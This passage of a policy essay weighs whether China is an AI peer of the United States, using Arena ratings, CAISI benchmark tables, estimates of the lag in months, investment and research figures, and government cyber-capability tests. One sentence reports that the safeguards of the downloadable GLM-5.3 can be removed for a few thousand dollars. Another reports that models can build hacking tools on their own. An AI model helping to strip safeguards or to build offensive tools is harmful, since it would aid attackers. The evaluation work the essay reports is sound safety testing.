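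Defenders of the commission answer that it gave the United States a necessary warning and a practical plan. Lamberth (2021) wrote in Defense One that the commission had done its job and that policymakers now had to act. She pointed out that the commission treated immigration reform as a "national security imperative" and looked for new ways to let people in, which suggests that it did not want to seal the country off. As Klein reported in the South China Morning Post, the commission also wrote that the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research" or cutting off all trade in technology. Klare acknowledged that the commission opposed severing all scientific links.

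This is a fair reply to anyone who says the commission wanted a complete break with China. It is a weaker reply to the charge of feeding a race, because the commission could oppose a complete break and still want a great deal of separation. It also wanted stricter visa checks on researchers linked to the Chinese military, and it wanted the US to be two generations ahead of China in chip manufacturing. Chinese officials could reasonably see that last aim as an attempt to hold their country back.

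Jason Matheny, who directed Georgetown's CSET while he sat on the commission, made the case for spending without relying on an alarming picture of China. He co-wrote a report that called for more investment in basic research. According to CSET's *Report R&D Funding Will Help U.S. Retain AI Lead Over China*, he and his co-authors concluded that accounts of China's advantages in AI development and data had been greatly exaggerated. Matheny wanted the United States to "double down on our asymmetrical strengths", meaning what it already did better than China.

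Schmidt later made an argument similar to the critics'. In 2024 the Review Commission had recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. In March 2025 Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang argued against such a project in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warning that an open American bid to control the most powerful AI would provoke China into hostile countermeasures.

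## Does the judgement fit the evidence of 2025 and 2026?

Schmidt's public estimate of the American lead in AI fell from two or three years to nothing during 2024. Since then, researchers and the American and British governments have published direct comparisons of the two countries' best models. Their results range from near equality to a gap of about eight months, mostly because they measured different things.

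### The 2.7% lead

In March 2026 the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 2.7% higher than the best Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview (1,503 to 1,464), according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Stanford HAI concluded that the gap between the two countries "has effectively closed".

The scores come from Arena, a website where users type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings, where only the difference between two ratings matters. Under the usual chess formula, a model that leads by 39 points should win about 56% of votes. The gap in May 2023 was more than 300 points by the figures in Fortune (2026), so the American model should have won about 85%.

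The 56% is more informative than the 2.7%, because Arena's scale has no natural zero. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model's score, its predictions would all stay the same, but the American lead would rise from 2.7% to 8.4%.

Arena is good evidence about what users like, but weaker evidence about how well models do difficult work. If someone asks for a polite email, both models will probably write a decent one, and the vote may come down to tone. Few people can judge a long proof or a large program at a glance. Stanford HAI also mentions research suggesting that companies can raise their scores by adapting models to the site.

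Other percentages are no easier to interpret. In October 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap had fallen to about 3%, from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Stanford HAI's 2.7% for March doesn't fit that series, so the two organisations can't have been measuring the same thing.

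### What harder tests found

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) scores models on whether they can complete set tasks. It belongs to NIST, the agency that ran the 2018 face-recognition test. In September 2025 NIST reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including V3.1, were behind the best American ones. CAISI then found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released that November, was the best Chinese model up to then but only modestly better than V3.1.

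On 1 May 2026 CAISI (2026) published results for a much stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in six of the nine tests, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 for comparison.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| School mathematics contest | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
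| Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 |

DeepSeek's model was close to the American ones in the first three tests and far behind in the others. One possible reason is that the first three are public, so developers can tune their models to them, or the questions can end up in the training data. CAISI keeps the program-rewriting test private, and few outsiders have seen the puzzles. But the hacking challenges are public too, and the gap there is large. Difficulty must also matter, because a test can't show much of a gap when every model scores above 90%.

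To combine the tests into one score, CAISI used item response theory, a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then rescaled them so that a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

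On that scale GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Opus 4.6, which led Arena by 39 points, was about 200 points ahead of DeepSeek's model here, which means it had about three times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 had about fourteen times the odds. The Arena gap and these gaps aren't directly comparable, because Arena measures users' votes rather than solved tasks and the Chinese models were different. Still, the American lead looks much larger on hard tasks than in users' votes.

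CAISI may be biased, because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to study Chinese models as part of an effort to keep America ahead. In its favour, it chose the tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions. It also reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests.

### How many months behind?

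Another measure of the gap is the age of the American model that a new Chinese model matches. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as good as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. In DeepSeek's own published results, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released in June. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released the previous December, which puts the lag at six months. Britain's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, tested only GLM-5.2's hacking ability and estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier models of the same kind. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that the gap was two to three months, but the article cites no test to support that figure.

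The difference between eight months in May and six in July isn't necessarily a trend, because the lag moves up and down anyway. It is smallest on the day a strong Chinese model comes out, and grows each time an American company releases something better, until the next Chinese release. A country that is six months behind at each launch, and launches every three months, can be nearly nine months behind just before the next one. This may partly explain why headlines conflicted in autumn 2026. In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described China as closing the gap, while in late November Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months.

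In the same month the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese models. Their chairmen wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds in critical areas of national security", above all in cybersecurity. Their main example is GLM-5.3, Z.ai's model from September. Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build complete hacking tools by itself, as Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier.

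The example undermines the word "safe", because anyone can download GLM-5.3, and the chairmen wrote that removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars. It doesn't show that the lag has gone, since five months is hardly different from six.

Most of these comparisons also leave out models that companies haven't released publicly. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations. It scored 80% in CAISI's program-rewriting test, against 42% for GLM-5.2, which came out two months later. The leading American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so the real gap is probably wider than the gap between public models. Chinese companies may also be holding models back, but outsiders can't test them to make the comparison.

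### Chips, money and people

In 2021 China was clearly not a peer in chip design or private investment, and both gaps are still wide.

No public figure directly compares the two countries' compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, because companies seldom disclose how many chips they own. The indirect evidence favours the United States. American rules restrict the sale of the best AI chips to China, and Ahmed lists these export controls among the main pressures on Chinese laboratories, which suggests that Chinese chips are not a full replacement. The American lead in chips is mostly in design, since factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that companies such as Nvidia sell. China has one advantage in running data centres, which need a great deal of electricity, because it leads in energy infrastructure, according to The Next Web (2026).

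Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to the AI Index figures in crypto.news (2026). Some news reports give the American figure as $258.9 billion, apparently because two digits were swapped. With either figure, American investment was more than twenty times China's. In 2019 it was between two and five times China's, depending on the source, so by this measure China is further from being a peer than it was when the commission reported.

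These totals cover only private money. The House committees found that leading Chinese developers are running at heavy losses with support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. The true gap must therefore be smaller than twenty to one, though these figures don't show by how much. A country's spending is also a poor guide to how good its models are, since Chinese companies have come within months of the American frontier with a small fraction of the private investment.

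Copying may explain some of that. A developer can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method known as distillation. According to the House committees, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models on a large scale. Copying does not reduce what Chinese models can do today, but it matters to whether China could take the lead, because a developer that depends on copying needs a stronger model to copy.

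The United States may be losing some of its advantage in people. The number of AI researchers moving there has dropped by 89% in seven years, crypto.news reported. Many leading researchers were already in the country, so the drop could weaken the US position more in the 2030s than it does now.

### Papers, patents and a forecast for 2025

China publishes more AI research than any other country. The Next Web put China's share at 23.2% of the world's AI publications and 69.7% of AI patents. China also pulled ahead in responsible AI, the study of safety, fairness and similar questions. It published 812 papers on the subject in 2025 to America's 394, according to ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026). As in 2021, these figures count papers and patents but don't measure their quality.

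The Allen Institute forecast that China would pass the United States in the most-cited 1% of AI papers by 2025, and Allison and Schmidt relied on that forecast. Paper counts can't show whether it was right, because a country with a quarter of all papers might have few of the most-cited ones or most of them. Citation counts aren't yet reliable either, because a paper from December 2025 has had only a year to collect citations, and early counts favour fashionable subjects and large research communities that cite their own members. A fair check would repeat the institute's method after a few more years, with the same database and the same definition of an AI paper.

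### Where China leads

The case for Chinese leadership is strongest in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In March 2026 the top open-weight model on Arena was Z.ai's GLM-5, and CAISI judged that its successor, GLM-5.2, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at release. The House committees concluded that the United States lacks a competitive alternative at the price and performance customers want.

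This lead is in a category that the strongest American companies have mostly chosen not to enter. Anthropic, for example, doesn't release the weights of its Claude models. The best closed model on Arena was still 49 points ahead of GLM-5. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes China's strategy as competing in areas other than the frontier, partly because of constraints on its industry and partly because of Beijing's goals.

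Use is harder to measure than quality. China Daily reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, with about 85 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) in 30 days. But OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, which gives them good reason to pick cheap ones, and its figures leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly. Download counts are also a poor measure of use, because a company can download a model once and serve millions of people with it, or download it every night and hardly use it. The House committees, which questioned Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash among others, found that American businesses use Chinese models widely but that much of this use is hard to trace.

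China is far ahead in industrial robots. It accounted for 54% of the world's new installations in 2024, ciw.news reported, and The Next Web reported that it was installing them at nine times the American rate. Per person, that is a little over twice the American rate. China also has an enormous manufacturing sector, and many factory robots only repeat a programmed movement, so the installation figures are good evidence of automation but only indirect evidence of AI.

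Driverless taxis are a better test of AI in use, because the software has to cope with whatever is on the road. Stanford HAI reports about 450,000 trips a week for the American company Waymo and 11 million fully driverless rides in 2025, or about 210,000 a week, for China's Apollo Go. Waymo seems well ahead, but Apollo Go was growing fast, so its average for the year understates its weekly rides by December. Neither figure covers a whole country. The letter's "leader in some applications" still fits China, but only if the applications are chosen carefully.

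### Military AI

The judgement came from a national security commission, but military AI is the field that outsiders are least able to check. Neither the US nor China publishes how well its software finds targets or steers groups of drones. Purchasing notices and patents show what an army wants, and parades show what it wants others to believe it has, so none of these establishes how well its systems work.

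Official assessments don't supply the missing evidence. The Review Commission's 2024 warning about American military leadership was about the future and didn't include a rating of the present. The House committees put part of their 2026 report in a classified annex.

Hacking is the closest thing to a military skill that anyone has tested in public. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) describes how Moonshot AI's newest model did in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. A second test used 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never took full control, while the best models did so about 20 times.

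These are large gaps, but GLM-5.3 came out within about two months and did much better than earlier Chinese models, so the July results were soon out of date. Unlike a real military network, the simulated one had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A real attacker also has human experts and private tools. These tests can't be used to rank the two countries' armed forces.

### What would make "peer" testable

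"A peer in many areas" can't be marked right or wrong without a named field, an indicator, a date and a threshold for how close counts as equal. The choice of threshold can decide the answer. For frontier models in spring 2026, China counts as a peer if the threshold is being within 50 points on Arena or less than a year behind. It falls far short if the threshold is being within 200 points of the best released American model on CAISI's scale.

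The claim that China could overtake the United States within a decade has a clearer deadline, 2031, but it is still hard to refute, because the commission gave China only a "reasonable chance", which is consistent with either outcome. Allison and Schmidt made a bolder forecast, that the United States would keep a narrow lead for five years and China would then move ahead. Those five years ended in August 2025. For frontier models, they were roughly right that the lead would be narrow by then, but so far wrong that China would take it, because the best American models have stayed ahead on hard tasks for more than a year since.

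The table applies the same approach to each field, using the latest figures above. "Roughly equal" means the US and China differ only slightly on the indicator.

| Field | Indicator | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday use of chatbots | Arena votes, March 2026 | Roughly equal |
| Hard tasks for frontier models | CAISI's combined score, May 2026 | United States |
| AI chips | Effect of export controls, 2026 | United States |
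| Private investment | Total for 2025 | United States |
| Volume of research | Share of papers and patents | China |
| Most influential research | Top 1% of cited papers, 2025 | Unclear |
| Open-weight models | Arena in March and CAISI in July 2026 | China |
| Industrial robots | New installations, 2024 | China |
| Driverless taxis | Rides, 2025 | Unclear |
| Military AI | No public test | Unclear |
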